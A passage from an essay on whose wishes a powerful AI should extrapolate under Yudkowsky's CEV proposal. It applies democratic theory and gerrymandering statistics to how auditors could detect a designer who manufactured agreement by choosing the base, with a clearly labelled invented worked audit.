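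Finally, the AI might make rules for the whole valley and enforce them. The sixty would then have to justify having this power at all. Paying for particular losses wouldn't be enough, because the AI would also decide what counts as a loss.

The base contains 60 percent of the people affected in both cases, so a head count does not distinguish the dam from the government. The cases differ in how much of people's lives the AI controls. The AI that Yudkowsky imagined would be like the valley's government, but for the whole world. He suggests that it might change the "background rules" of life, and nobody could avoid such a change. His example of an existing rule is that people age and grow weaker.

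### The all-affected principle

Democratic theorists have two main principles for deciding when outsiders should take part. One, which Fung and Gray (2024) state in *The All-Affected Principle*, is that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Under this principle, the forty have no claim over the sixty's houses, but they have a claim over the river if the AI dams it, and over everything if the AI governs the valley.

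The principle is hard to apply because it is unclear who counts as affected. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether it covers every interest or only especially significant ones, and whether a decision must actually, probably or possibly affect someone for them to have a claim. If every interest counts, a downstream resident who is disgusted by what people upstream eat has a claim to influence their diet, and no group can govern only itself.

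Limiting the principle to people who are actually affected leads to a paradox. Suppose the sixty can get water from a dam or a well, and only the dam would harm the forty. If the sixty decide alone, they choose the dam. If all hundred decide and opposition counts double, the forty can block the dam, so the group chooses the well. The forty are then unaffected, so they had no right to take part, but without them the sixty would have chosen the dam.

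Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), avoids this by reading the principle to cover everyone a decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* judges this the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries. Almost any law might affect some foreigner, so almost every electorate would have to include the whole world.

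This is a serious objection to using the principle for countries, but less serious for a very powerful AI, which might affect everyone anyway. For an AI that runs sixty people's farms, the expansive reading implies that the limits must apply to what the AI can do. If it could dam the river but has so far chosen not to, the forty already have a claim.

According to the same paper, the principle also excludes people. If the AI has to decide about a footpath that only the forty use, the sixty should have no influence over the decision. The paper also questions whether people who get a say because their interests are at stake should all get an equal say. If the dam would destroy a year's harvest for each person downstream and give each person upstream a greener lawn, equal votes would let sixty small interests outweigh forty large ones. Yudkowsky's proposal partly avoids this because it gives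 more weight to strongly held wishes.

### The all-subjected principle

The other principle is based on whom a government coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from the premise that political power must be democratically justified to everyone over whom it is exercised. He argues that because a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, the state must justify them to foreigners too, and citizens have no right to set them alone.

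If the sixty's AI governs the valley, the forty are subject to it and must have a say. If it only dams the river, it takes their water without coercing them, so the principle gives them no claim unless the AI also stops them from removing the dam. But the forty can have a claim even when the AI runs only the sixty's houses and fields. If it keeps the forty off that land by force, it owes them a justification for excluding them, but not for anything the sixty do there.

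Abizadeh bases the principle on Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy. An autonomous person needs the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's wills. Coercion always takes away some independence, even if it leaves plenty of good options. It includes physically preventing an action as well as threatening to punish it. An AI that made every gun in the valley stop working would therefore be coercing people, even if it had no police and punished nobody.

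The main objection to the all-subjected principle is that it misses serious harm done without coercion, such as the dry riverbed. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties even in its best version. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which would have to supplement it anyway.

Other critics think the principle includes too many people. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that a state owes democratic legitimation only to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to its coercion. On this view, a traveler whom the AI turns away from the fence once might have no claim. The forty would still have a claim if the AI governed the valley and they had nowhere else to go, and so would everyone if an AI controlled the world.

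### Caring about people and giving them a say

Even if the sixty are kind and would protect the forty anyway, as a designer might reply, that may not be enough. In his article, Abizadeh distinguishes a liberal standard, under which a law must be justifiable to each person as free and equal, from a democratic one, under which people must actually take part in making it. An enlightened autocrat could meet the liberal standard but not the democratic one. Similarly, slaves whose master allows them many good options still live under another person's will.

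By Abizadeh's democratic standard, even members of the base don't have much of a say. The AI predicts what they would want without asking them to argue or vote. Yudkowsky expects a gradual change to direct voting as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. At the start, though, members have a say only because a change in what they would want could change what the AI does, even if nobody else cared about them. Outsiders can influence the AI only through members who care about them.

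It may be better to care for some beings without giving them a say. Arbital argues against extrapolating the volitions of other mammals. People might be wrong to think that animals matter in this way, and if they are right, their own extrapolated volitions will protect animals. Animals' extrapolated volitions might also be very strange. But Arbital admits that the same reasoning could justify extrapolating only the project's contributors, so it adds that animals don't sponsor the project and can't get angry about being left out.

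Small children and uncontacted tribes can't object either, but Arbital would include them. Its reasons include that they will live in the future the AI shapes and that ignoring powerless living people seems especially inconsiderate. Both reasons could also apply to living animals, so they don't fully explain why Arbital treats them differently.

How well a kind base protects those left out depends on how many of its members object on their behalf. Suppose the forty hold a noisy religious festival, and the AI is considering whether to stop it. All forty would object. Of the sixty, 45 would want it stopped and 15 would object out of sympathy. With everyone in the base and opposition counting double, the proposal to stop it scores $45 - 110 = -65$, and the festival continues. With only the sixty in the base, it scores $45 - 30 = 15$, and the AI stops the festival. If five of the 45 had sympathized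 instead, the score would have been zero and the festival would have continued.

A designer who selects people by agreement leaves fewer such sympathizers in the base. The 15 are now dissenters inside it, and removing them raises the score from 15 to 45. The outsiders' protection therefore depends on the same values the designer used to choose the members, and the members most willing to defend outsiders are the next to be removed.

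The sixty may include as many sympathizers as any other group if the designer chose them for something unrelated to the festival, and more if the designer chose them for kindness. But kind people can still be wrong about what is good for others. Yudkowsky warns that humans have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He thinks a friend's disagreement should usually settle the matter once the friend has heard the argument. Outsiders cannot refuse the base's help in this way.

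A designer who is confident that the sixty are kind should expect little to change if the forty are included. If including them would greatly change how the AI treats them, the sixty were not protecting the forty as they wanted to be protected. The designer might still have another reason to leave the forty out, such as the danger they pose to others, but would have to defend that reason separately.

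### Why people might fight over the base

Yudkowsky also argues, on practical grounds, against giving people living now a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. He imagines Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Nobody except Dennis would want programmers to accept this claim. Any group that claims the AI for itself will face the same opposition from everyone outside it.

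Arbital argues that people can agree more easily on a method than on its results. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron could both agree to let an AI settle the question using probability theory, especially before they know its answer. Likewise, two people who expect their extrapolated volitions to conflict could both accept a rule that includes everyone. If the designer instead announces that only the sixty count, the forty know they have lost before the AI has worked anything out.

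A simple model shows when a group would fight. Suppose it has a chance $p$ of seizing the project, values control at $V$, and would pay a cost $c$ for trying. If losing is worth nothing apart from the cost, the group has no reason to fight as long as the value $u$ that it expects from leaving the project alone satisfies

$$u \ge pV - c.$$

If $V$ is 10, $c$ is 1 and the forty have a 30 percent chance of winning, they will accept anything worth at least 2. They will fight if exclusion leaves them with nothing, but not if membership is worth 5 to them.

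In the same model, equal shares could cause a fight. A company that owns the computers and has a 90 percent chance of winning would accept nothing below 8. If an equal share is worth 5 to the company's owners, they would do better to seize the project. The earlier commenter on Arbital's article about researchers, investors and regulators raises this problem, and suggests that someone who wants peace should instead give each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect.

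The commenter also doubts that "everyone alive, equally" is obvious enough for people to settle on it without argument. A rich person might propose weighting people by their current influence, and a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived. The commenter asks what a considerate person should do on becoming dictator of the world, since dividing all resources equally and leaving them where they are would both provoke justified objections.

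A powerful AI might produce so much wealth that even an equal share would satisfy people who are rich now. The commenter thinks equal sharing could work for those who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and more wealth does not stop those wishes from conflicting.

Giving the powerful larger shares would also give every group a reason to arm itself before the designer fixes the base, because in the model the value a group can demand rises with its chance of winning. Equal shares don't reward this. Yudkowsky does not claim that they guarantee peace, and says he doesn't know whether careful AI projects would have anything left to fight over. The argument also gives no reason to include people who can't fight, so the case for including infants has to rest on fairness or on the interests of adults who would fight for them.

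### One person among billions

Including everyone gives each person a say, but it may be a tiny one. If each of 8 billion other people were equally likely to favor either side, one additional person would decide a majority vote about once in 110,000 decisions. If the others leaned even slightly to one side, that person would almost never decide it. This may be acceptable when the vote is about whether to settle Mars, but it is more alarming when the vote is about what the AI should do to that person.

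Thomas Cederborg makes this objection in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). The post starts from the bargaining problem in the earlier heaven and hell example, where a few people who want to hurt everyone else can extract huge concessions. Cederborg adds that the others might even agree to severe punishment if the AI could imagine something far worse to threaten them with.

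Cederborg traces the problem to how the AI adopts preferences about a particular person, whom he calls Steve. Billions of people influence which preferences about Steve the AI adopts, so Steve has no meaningful control over them. Changing the bargaining rule may remove the fanatics' threat, but it doesn't give Steve this control. Cederborg says Steve lacks it under any AI that does what a group wants, however one defines the group's wishes.

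In a comment on his later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg compares a group and its members to a man and his cells. If the man wants to upload his mind to a computer, for example, an AI that does what he wants might destroy every cell in his body. The AI wouldn't have malfunctioned, because the man and his cells are different things. Similarly, an AI could correctly carry out a group's wishes and still be terrible for the individuals in it.

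Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about Steve unless it shows concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else. On any ordinary reading, it excludes the fanatics' wish to torture Steve, so they can't use that wish as a threat.

Much depends on how the rule's terms are defined. A fanatic might sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul, and call that concern for his well-being. If Steve assaults people, he probably won't approve of their wish to lock him up. They could say this wish is about their own safety, but the fanatic could also claim to be protecting the neighbors from heresy. Cederborg presents the rule as the start of a large family of designs, and considers individual control necessary but not sufficient for a good design.

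Another safeguard is to launch an AI only if nobody would consider the result worse than having no AI. Cederborg replies that two people could make this condition impossible to meet. One believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish a certain heretic, and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. The other is the heretic, who strongly objects to being punished. A commenter estimated a 20 percent chance that such people would leave no acceptable option. The believer might change his mind under extrapolation, or might accept an AI that had no duty to punish anyone because it was unable to.

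Including everyone therefore helps the forty more than it helps Steve. In a base of a hundred where opposition counts double, the forty can block any proposal they all oppose, but Steve can't block anything alone. He might even be safer with a selective base that left out the fanatics, though he would then depend on the designer to recognize them. A rule like Cederborg's could protect him in either base. It could also protect people outside a selective base, if the designer made it cover everyone the AI reaches.

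### Groups that govern themselves

Perhaps the sixty and the forty should each have an AI that acts only within their own part of the valley. The earlier proposal to extrapolate clusters of people separately could work this way. Each group would then need little more than its own members' consent, and the two groups would not have to fight over a single base. They would still need common rules for whatever they share.

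Yudkowsky considered the extreme version, where each individual gets a separate AI-backed wish, and thought it might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting point. Humankind acting together could decide to split up, but separately extrapolated individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules between them, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. Separate clusters have the same problem unless they share a way to change the rules. Someone must then decide who takes part in changing them, and Whelan's regress returns for a smaller range of questions.

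One of those questions is how to divide resources such as the river. Dividing them by population, which seems fair, rewards growth. If the forty become eighty while the sixty stay at sixty, the growing group's share rises from 40 percent to 57. Fixed shares avoid this but leave each of the forty's descendants with half as much as each of the forty had. Larger resources, such as other planets, would raise the same difficulty.

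The groups also have to decide whether one may do something within its own borders that the other finds intolerable. According to Arbital, a small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could probably prevent it in a common base, because most people wouldn't gain much from it. If the groups separate, that minority loses its influence over how everyone else treats animals. A group of callous people could also create artificial minds and hurt them, with nobody else in the group to object. Preventing this would require rules that no group can change for itself.

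Children are a further problem because they don't choose the group they are born into. Yudkowsky notes that a six-month-old's mind may not contain a wish to become an ordinary adult. If an AI extrapolated the infant's volition in isolation, the infant might become something very strange. He therefore thinks it may be right for other people's wishes to guide an infant's development, perhaps until the child is old enough to choose. If that guidance came only from the parents' cluster, a sect could raise children who would never want to leave. Outsiders might want some say in the children's education, and the sect would regard that as interference. People with severe brain damage or Alzheimer's disease raise similar questions about who may decide for them.

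A right to leave would make separate government much easier to defend, because people who stay would be giving something closer to consent. But to use that right, a person needs somewhere to go, knowledge of what life is like there, and perhaps a share of the group's resources. A group that dislikes losing members has no reason to provide these, so an outside body would have to enforce the right. Voluntary departures would also raise agreement among those who stay, without anyone expelling the dissenters.

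A group may refuse a person who wants to join. By Abizadeh's argument, the group can't set its entry rules alone, because it enforces them against outsiders too. He notes that places can have separate governments without each controlling its own borders. For example, people move freely between the Canadian provinces of Ontario and Manitoba under rules that the two set jointly through federal institutions.

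## How to test whether agreement was manufactured

A designer who reports that a base agrees may have found that agreement by luck, by applying a sensible criterion, or by trying one boundary after another. The reported figure can be the same in all three cases, so an auditor has to find out how the designer chose the boundary and how the agreement changes when the people or the questions change.

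### Yudkowsky's limits on searching

Yudkowsky calls a problem of this sort gerrymandering. He imagines programmers who have rejected a callous majority's wishes and are looking for something else to extrapolate. They would be gerrymandering if they searched through acceptable solutions for one that suited them especially well. He would allow them at least three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, but would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen. He thinks even one failure should make them rethink their strategy. Arbital similarly warns against a dozen tries, because the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden.

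The other passage asks what to do if humankind's wishes don't cohere. Yudkowsky would let programmers search among plausible definitions of what humankind "wants" for one that gives a coherent output, on five conditions:

1. The search looks only for coherence and imposes no other constraints.
2. It covers a small number of possibilities.
3. It accepts a result that is good enough instead of seeking the best one.
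4. The method doesn't force coherence where none exists.
5. A "Last Judge" looks at the actual answer and checks that it makes sense.

In his example, the search varies how far to extrapolate and tries two orders of evaluation. If neither order works, the AI concludes that humankind doesn't want anything.

Both passages discuss methods of asking what humanity wants, not choosing a subset of living people. Yudkowsky expected coherence to increase as people learned facts, solved problems better and dropped impulses they would disown. These changes affect what the same people want. Choosing a new base changes which people the AI asks, so his conditions don't automatically apply to that choice.

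If programmers select only for coherence, they can't also screen for outcomes they like. This rule does little harm when every candidate method consults everyone. But when the candidates are groups of people, the same search could select just two people who agree, so a designer needs further requirements. Even then, nobody should choose a group because of what its members want.

Limiting the number of tries is a good safeguard when nobody can foresee the results. Programmers can't know what a new method of extrapolation will produce until an AI runs it, but a designer can guess many people's opinions from their votes or their religion. In the group of ten that splits six to four, a designer who knows the camps needs to consider only two bases to get a unanimous answer either way. The limit therefore works only if the designer also drew up the list of candidates without knowing people's answers.

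Accepting a good-enough result works like the thresholds discussed earlier. Several bases with opposite wishes may pass, and the order of the list then decides between them. If the list begins with all of humankind, the basis that includes everyone is at least tried first.

The ban on forcing coherence is the hardest condition to transfer from methods to bases. Leaving out dissenters forces a base to cohere, so the ban would rule out choosing people by agreement at all. But the first condition would have the designer search only for agreement, so the two conditions conflict when applied to bases, even though they are compatible for methods.

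The Last Judge would be someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who answers only yes or no. The judge could stop a horror, but might well approve a reasonable-looking wish that 40 percent of the affected people oppose, because the wish doesn't show whose values were left out. To check the choice of whose values to extrapolate, the judge would have to see who was excluded and what they object to. Repeated vetoes also help a designer learn what will pass. Arbital's version prevents this by letting no information except the "no" reach the programmers, for example by putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

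### How many bases could the designer have tried?

A designer who chooses among $k$ candidates has a search budget of $\log_2 k$ bits, which is about 1.6 bits for three candidates and 4 bits for sixteen. If the designer may choose any subset of $n$ people, the budget is $n$ bits, one for each decision to include or exclude someone. A group of a hundred people has about $10^{30}$ subsets.

Yudkowsky's example may exceed his limit. Ten distances of extrapolation and two orders of evaluation make twenty combinations, or 4.3 bits. But neighboring distances would probably give similar answers, which reduces the effective number of combinations.

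Testing more bases makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a base whose members don't agree in general still passes a coherence test by chance 5 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ such bases passes is $1 - 0.95^k$.

| Unsuitable bases tried | Search budget | Chance that at least one passes | Pass rate per base that keeps the total at 5% or less |
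|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 bits | 14% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 56% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 99% | 0.05% |

The last column divides 5 percent by the number of bases, so each extra bit of search halves the pass rate an auditor can allow. Real candidate bases often overlap, and two that share most of their members tend to pass or fail together. This makes a lucky pass less likely than the table shows, but the stricter pass rates remain safe whatever the overlap. If every subset of a hundred people were available, no practical test could be strict enough.

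The auditor should count the bases that the designer could have tried as well as those tried. A designer who looks through a survey and then proposes a single base has in effect compared many without leaving a record. If a designer planned to work through a list until a base passed, the auditor should count the whole list, even if the first base passed.

A large number of possible selections doesn't necessarily mean that the designer could manufacture agreement. A lottery that draws 300 people from all of humankind has an enormous number of possible results, but the designer doesn't choose among them. The test should count only choices that could respond to people's opinions, such as drawing again after seeing an unwelcome result.

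The easiest way to evade the test is to hide failed attempts, and this can happen even if no designer is dishonest. If sixteen teams each test one base and only the successful ones publish, readers will see only one attempt for each success. Teams could prevent this by registering their candidate bases before testing them and reporting every result.

### Comparing a base with neutral alternatives

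Counting tries doesn't tell an auditor how much agreement to expect from an honestly chosen base. Researchers who study voting districts have a similar difficulty. A party can win few seats because opponents rigged the map or because its voters live close together. In North Carolina in 2012, Democratic candidates for the US House of Representatives received over half the votes but won four of the thirteen seats.

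To separate the two explanations, *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina* (Herschlag, Kang and colleagues, 2018) compared the state's maps with 24,518 maps that a computer drew without using party votes. The program repeatedly moved small voting areas between neighboring districts at random, favoring maps with equal populations, compact districts and few divided counties. It also kept enough Black voters together in two districts to satisfy the Voting Rights Act. The researchers discarded maps that did not meet minimum standards, then recounted the real votes under each remaining map, assuming people would still vote for the same party.

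| Democratic seats | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps, 2012 votes | 0 | 0 | 89 | 2,875 | 9,455 | 9,690 | 2,288 | 121 |
| Maps, 2016 votes | 1 | 162 | 6,861 | 13,510 | 3,881 | 103 | 0 | 0 |

Democrats won four seats in 2012, a result that appeared in 0.4 percent of the maps. Under a new map in 2016 they won three, which appeared in 0.7 percent. As a control, Herschlag and colleagues tested a map that ten retired judges, five from each party, had drawn without using election results. It would have given Democrats six seats in 2012, which appeared in 39 percent of the maps, and four in 2016, which appeared in 28 percent. Geography therefore explains part of the Democrats' disadvantage in 2016, but not all of it.

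An auditor could adapt the method to an extrapolation base in four steps:

1. Write neutral rules for an acceptable base, such as its size and the regions it must cover.
2. Draw thousands of bases that follow those rules without looking at anyone's opinions.
3. Measure agreement in each on the same questions.
4. Find what share of them agree at least as much as the proposed base does.

If hardly any randomly chosen groups agree as much as the designer's group does, the designer probably chose people for their agreement or for something correlated with it. *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021) similarly says that an extreme outlier in districting may indicate some goal beyond the stated legal criteria. The comparison doesn't require honest designers to choose at random, a point *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020) makes about the people who draw districts.

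Comparing a group with random samples of the population can make ordinary agreement look manufactured. Suppose a country splits 60 to 40 on some question, and a town of a hundred people splits 72 to 28. About 99 percent of random groups of a hundred would be less lopsided, but many ordinary towns might lean that far because neighbors influence one another. An auditor should compare a town with other towns, and a profession with other professions.

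The test therefore depends heavily on who writes the neutral rules. The official criteria for North Carolina's 2016 map included a "Partisan Advantage" clause that sought to fix the number of seats for each party. The enacted map would have looked normal among maps drawn under that clause. Herschlag and colleagues instead used House Bill 92, which had passed one chamber of the legislature and prohibited the use of past votes. The designer of a base could likewise make its agreement look normal by requiring every alternative base to share certain values.

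Critics can rig the comparison too. *Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions* (2019) warns that it is easy to fabricate a set of alternatives in which any given map looks like an outlier. People with no stake in what the AI does should set the rules for the comparison before anyone surveys opinions. If the designer and the people left out can't agree on who should set them, each side could propose rules and the auditor could publish the results under both. If both sets of rules are reasonable but lead to opposite results, the audit is inconclusive. Herschlag and colleagues found no single correct way to weight their criteria, so they varied the weights, the minimum standards and the measure of compactness, and the results barely changed.

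A designer who knows a test's pass mark can aim to barely pass. Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, used a search program to find maps that gave one party an extreme number of seats while keeping a standard measure of gerrymandering within a preset limit. They succeeded with each of four measures, and found one map that met all four limits. They conclude that fixing such limits in advance is a mistake.

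A designer can use the same trick on a base. Suppose an auditor only suspects bases with mean pairwise agreement of at least 0.7. From a population of 60 supporters and 40 opponents, the designer can keep all 60 supporters and 15 of the opponents. Agreement is then 0.68, but the wish scores $60 - 30 = 30$ when opposition counts double, instead of $-20$ with everyone included. The auditor should therefore compare what the AI would do under the neutral bases, as well as the level of agreement within them.

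Before trusting a test for manufactured agreement, an auditor could build some bases for maximum agreement and check that the test flags them. Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*. They generated deliberately biased maps of North Carolina to see when a test used in court would miss them. Whether the test caught these maps depended mainly on which measure of bias the researchers used, and much less on the party, the election year or the length of the computer run.

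### Questions kept back

If a designer searches for people who agree, they may agree only on the questions used in the search. Suppose 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions at random. There are 32 possible sets of answers, so about 31 people will give each set. A designer who chooses one of these groups as the base can report that its members agree on all five questions. But if they also answer a sixth question at random, any two of them will have only a 50% chance of agreeing, the same as any two of the 1,000.

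An auditor divides the questions at random before anyone has seen the answers. The designer gets one part, and someone else keeps the rest until the designer has named the base. The auditor then compares how often people in the base agree on the held-out questions with how often people in the whole population do. A fixed threshold for agreement would be misleading, because if 90 percent of the population answers yes to a question, two people chosen at random will agree on it 82 percent of the time.

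One held-out question isn't enough for a small base. If 31 people answer at random, they will split 21 to 10 or more unevenly about 7 percent of the time. A dozen questions on the same subject would give a steadier result. But the designer can't use them again once someone has seen the result and proposed a different base, because the questions have then become part of the search.

A base whose agreement was not manufactured can still fail this test if the new questions are about an unrelated topic. People who agree on when an AI should prevent a war may disagree about pizza toppings. A designer could also cheat to help a base pass by supplying held-out questions that merely reword the earlier ones.

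Passing this test shows that the agreement extends beyond the original questions, but not that the designer admitted people regardless of their opinions. A designer who admits only members of one political party will probably find that they agree on many held-out political questions too. To detect this kind of selection, an auditor has to look at the people outside the base.

### Moving the boundary slightly

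Herschlag and colleagues also compared each map with more than 2,300 close variants, in which no district differed from the original by more than 40 of the state's roughly 2,700 voting areas. They measured how far the vote shares in each map's districts were from those typical of the neutral maps. The enacted maps of 2012 and 2016 were much further from typical than their variants were, while the judges' map ranked in the middle of its variants. Almost any small change made the enacted maps less partisan, so they had probably been carefully adjusted.

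*Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (2016) turns this idea into a formal test. It starts from the map in question and makes a long series of random changes. If the map had been drawn at random from the neutral ones, the chance that it would be among the most extreme fraction $\varepsilon$ of the maps that appear along the way would be at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. For example, such a map would have at most a 1 percent chance of being the most extreme of 20,000, counting itself. The square root makes the test less sensitive, but nobody has to prove that the changes went on long enough to reach a fair sample of all maps. Experts used the test in a 2018 case in which a court struck down Pennsylvania's congressional map. *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* (Chikina, Frieze and colleagues, 2019) refines the test so that it can show that a map is extremely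 fragile compared with other maps, and not merely atypical.

To test the choice of base, the auditor could swap a few members for people who narrowly missed the criterion, or move a cut-off by a year. The auditor would then check whether the AI would act differently and whether agreement nearly always falls. If the designer didn't choose people for agreement, some small changes should raise it and others lower it.

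An honestly chosen but closely divided base may give a false alarm. If its members split 51 to 49 under majority rule, exchanging two people can reverse the decision. Agreement among islanders might also fall whenever a mainlander replaces one of them, because the sea separates two cultures.

A designer can most easily evade this check by excluding more people, because small changes to the group expose only a designer who excluded just enough opponents for the wish to pass. In the earlier case, there were 60 supporters and 40 opponents, and opposition counted double. The auditor would have to restore only one opponent to block the wish if the designer had left out 11, but 30 if the designer had left out all 40.

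### Restoring the people left out

The most direct test is to put everyone who was excluded back and run the same questions again. If the designer added people or changed anyone's weight, the auditor should undo that too. The auditor should report the level of agreement with and without the excluded people, and list each action the AI would no longer take once they are included. The auditor should also report how many of the excluded people oppose each action and how strongly, because an overall average can hide a small group with a serious objection.

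"Everyone" has to mean the people the AI would affect, including any who had no say even before the latest boundary was drawn, like most of Tuskegee's Black residents.

Agreement will often fall for innocent reasons when excluded people are added back. If the AI only schedules one town's buses, adding the rest of the country will produce disagreement about routes that most of the new people never use. In a survey, some of the people added back may also object because they misunderstood the question.

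A designer can weaken the check by asking everyone something vague, such as whether an AI should benefit humanity. Nearly all the excluded people will say yes, including those who would oppose what the AI is about to do. The questions should therefore describe particular actions.

Sometimes nobody knows what the excluded people think, as with those Huang and colleagues screened out of their experiment. The auditor should survey them if possible. If not, the base's composition may give some warning. *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps* (2022) measures how far apart two maps are without using election results, and reports that gerrymandered maps lie very far from the most central ones. An auditor could similarly compare the ages, languages and regions in a base with those in neutral bases. An unusual mix wouldn't prove that the base agrees too much, but it would show whom to survey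 first.

### Stating the rule without anyone's answers

A simpler check, which requires no data, is whether the designer can state the rule for membership without mentioning what anyone wants, believes or would answer. "Everyone alive on the first of January" passes, but "everyone who respects human dignity" fails because someone must examine people's values to apply it.

Vague rules such as "the wise" need a second step. The auditor gives the rule to several people who have never seen the survey and asks each to list the members. If their lists differ greatly from the designer's, the rule didn't determine who belongs, and the designer may have chosen members partly by their opinions.

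Some good rules fail this check. One example is a survey rule that excludes people who can't answer a factual question about the text they have just read, which tests comprehension rather than values. Another is a rule that excludes people who would disregard others if they had the power. These rules need a separate defense, but they don't necessarily select people by agreement.

A designer can evade the check with a proxy such as an address, a language or a prize. Alabama's law gave Tuskegee a 28-sided boundary without having to mention anyone's vote. Long lists of exceptions are a warning sign, since each exception gives the designer another choice, but a tidy rule can have the same effect. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) reports that after a court struck down a particularly irregular map in North Carolina, the replacement scored much better on measures of shape but had similar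 partisan properties. The auditor should therefore also ask how many equally natural rules the designer could have chosen. A thousand such rules would give a search budget of about ten bits, however simple the chosen one looks.

### A worked audit

Nobody can yet compute an extrapolated volition, so for now these tests apply only to proxies such as surveys, and the results may not carry over to extrapolated volitions. Knowing more might lead a base that disagrees in a survey to agree, or split one that agrees. Every figure in the following example is invented.

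A country has 20 provinces. A survey asks 50 people in each province 20 yes-or-no questions about what an AI should do. The designer sees the answers to ten questions, and the auditors withhold the answers to the other ten. The designer then proposes a base of the 250 respondents from five provinces, described as those "with a strong tradition of town meetings". The designer reports that this was the first base tried.

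There are 15,504 ways to choose five provinces out of 20, so the budget could have been as large as 14 bits. The auditors can examine every combination. An outside panel has ruled that any five provinces count as a neutral alternative. The designer wanted to allow only provinces with a tradition of town meetings, but says there are only five of those, which would leave no alternatives to compare. The proposed base has the third-highest agreement of all the combinations.

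The auditors also draw five provinces by lot as a control. They then pick the five provinces that agree most on the designer's ten questions, to see what a manufactured base looks like.

| Mean pairwise agreement (invented figures) | Designer's ten questions | Ten held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Five provinces drawn by lot | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Designer's five provinces | 0.78 | 0.60 |
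| Five provinces picked for agreement | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Agreement is 0.21 higher in the proposed base than in the country on the questions the designer saw, but 0.04 higher on the held-out questions, so about four-fifths of the advantage disappears. The deliberately manufactured base shows nearly the same pattern.

Next, the auditors replace one of the five provinces with one of the other 15, which they can do in 75 ways. Agreement on the designer's questions falls in 74 of them. But none of the replacements changes what the AI would do about the most disputed question, whether to phase out private cars. In the base, 225 people are in favor and 25 against. Opposition counts double, so the score is $225 - 50 = 175$. Even if 50 opponents replaced 50 supporters, the score would still be positive, at $175 - 150 = 25$.

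Restoring everyone does change the result. The 750 people left out are evenly divided, so the whole country has 600 in favor and 400 against. The score is then $600 - 800 = -200$, and the AI should leave cars alone.

The designer's rule doesn't refer to anyone's answers, so it passes the simplest form of the last check. The auditors then ask two historians, who haven't seen the survey, to name the five provinces with the strongest tradition of town meetings. Each historian's list shares only two provinces with the designer's.

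None of this proves that the designer searched for agreement, since five provinces picked at random would be among the top three combinations about once in 5,000 times. The designer might also reply that town meetings teach people to agree, at least about the kinds of questions they debate there. If so, the historians' provinces should also agree unusually well on the designer's ten questions. But their agreement is 0.58 on one list and 0.59 on the other, about the same as in the provinces drawn by lot.

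## How to choose the base without using agreement

A designer can avoid selecting people by agreement by settling who counts before learning what anyone wants. There are five steps, and they work only in this order:

1. State the ground for membership, which is the reason a person has a claim to be in the base.
2. Fix the boundary, a rule that turns this reason into a list of people.
3. Publish the ground, the boundary and the way of measuring agreement.
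4. Measure coherence once.
5. Let the AI act only where it finds coherence.

### What the steps prevent and what they cost

Requiring designers to state why people count before they choose whom to include stops them from picking a group they like and then looking for a reason. It also commits them to including everyone the reason covers. A designer who says that people count because they will have to live under the AI must include even those whose wishes he or she dreads.

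A ground for choosing the base still leaves room for interpretation, so the designer also needs a precise boundary. "Everyone alive" needs a date, because several hundred thousand babies are born every day. The designer must also decide whether to count people whose bodies are frozen in the hope of revival. Arbital would include them if they can be revived. Any cut-off date arbitrarily excludes someone born an hour later, but this does little harm, because the hour of a person's birth has almost nothing to do with their opinions.

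Publishing the boundary lets people who have been left out object while the designer can still change it, and shows whether the designer redraws it later. The designer should publish it before the measurement because, as with Arbital's two scientists, people agree more easily on a method before they know its results. Publishing it also gives people time to exploit the rule. If the base is the residents of one country, others may move there to be counted, though a cut-off date in the past would remove their reason to do so.

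Measuring once keeps the search budget at zero bits, but it makes mistakes harder to fix. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI to extrapolate their volition. If they look at the result first, they may override it in horror because it contains no glorious deaths in combat. If they refuse on principle to look and have made a programming error, the AI may turn their world into paperclips. A designer can reduce this danger by first testing the whole method on invented people with known wishes. If a fault still turns up in the real measurement, the designer may fix the method and run it again, but only on the same people, and should count the extra attempt.

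The last step stops the designer from filling the gaps with personal preferences, at the price of an AI that may do very little.

A base could admit others later. Yudkowsky describes his proposal as an "initial dynamic", a starting process that humankind's volition could rewrite. Arbital defends leaving out animals and the dead on the grounds that the living can include them later if that turns out to be right. Removing members is harder, because they would have a say in their own removal. But anyone left out at the start depends on the goodwill of those included, so a designer should leave out only those whose claim to inclusion is doubtful.

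### Everyone alive, everyone affected, or the contributors

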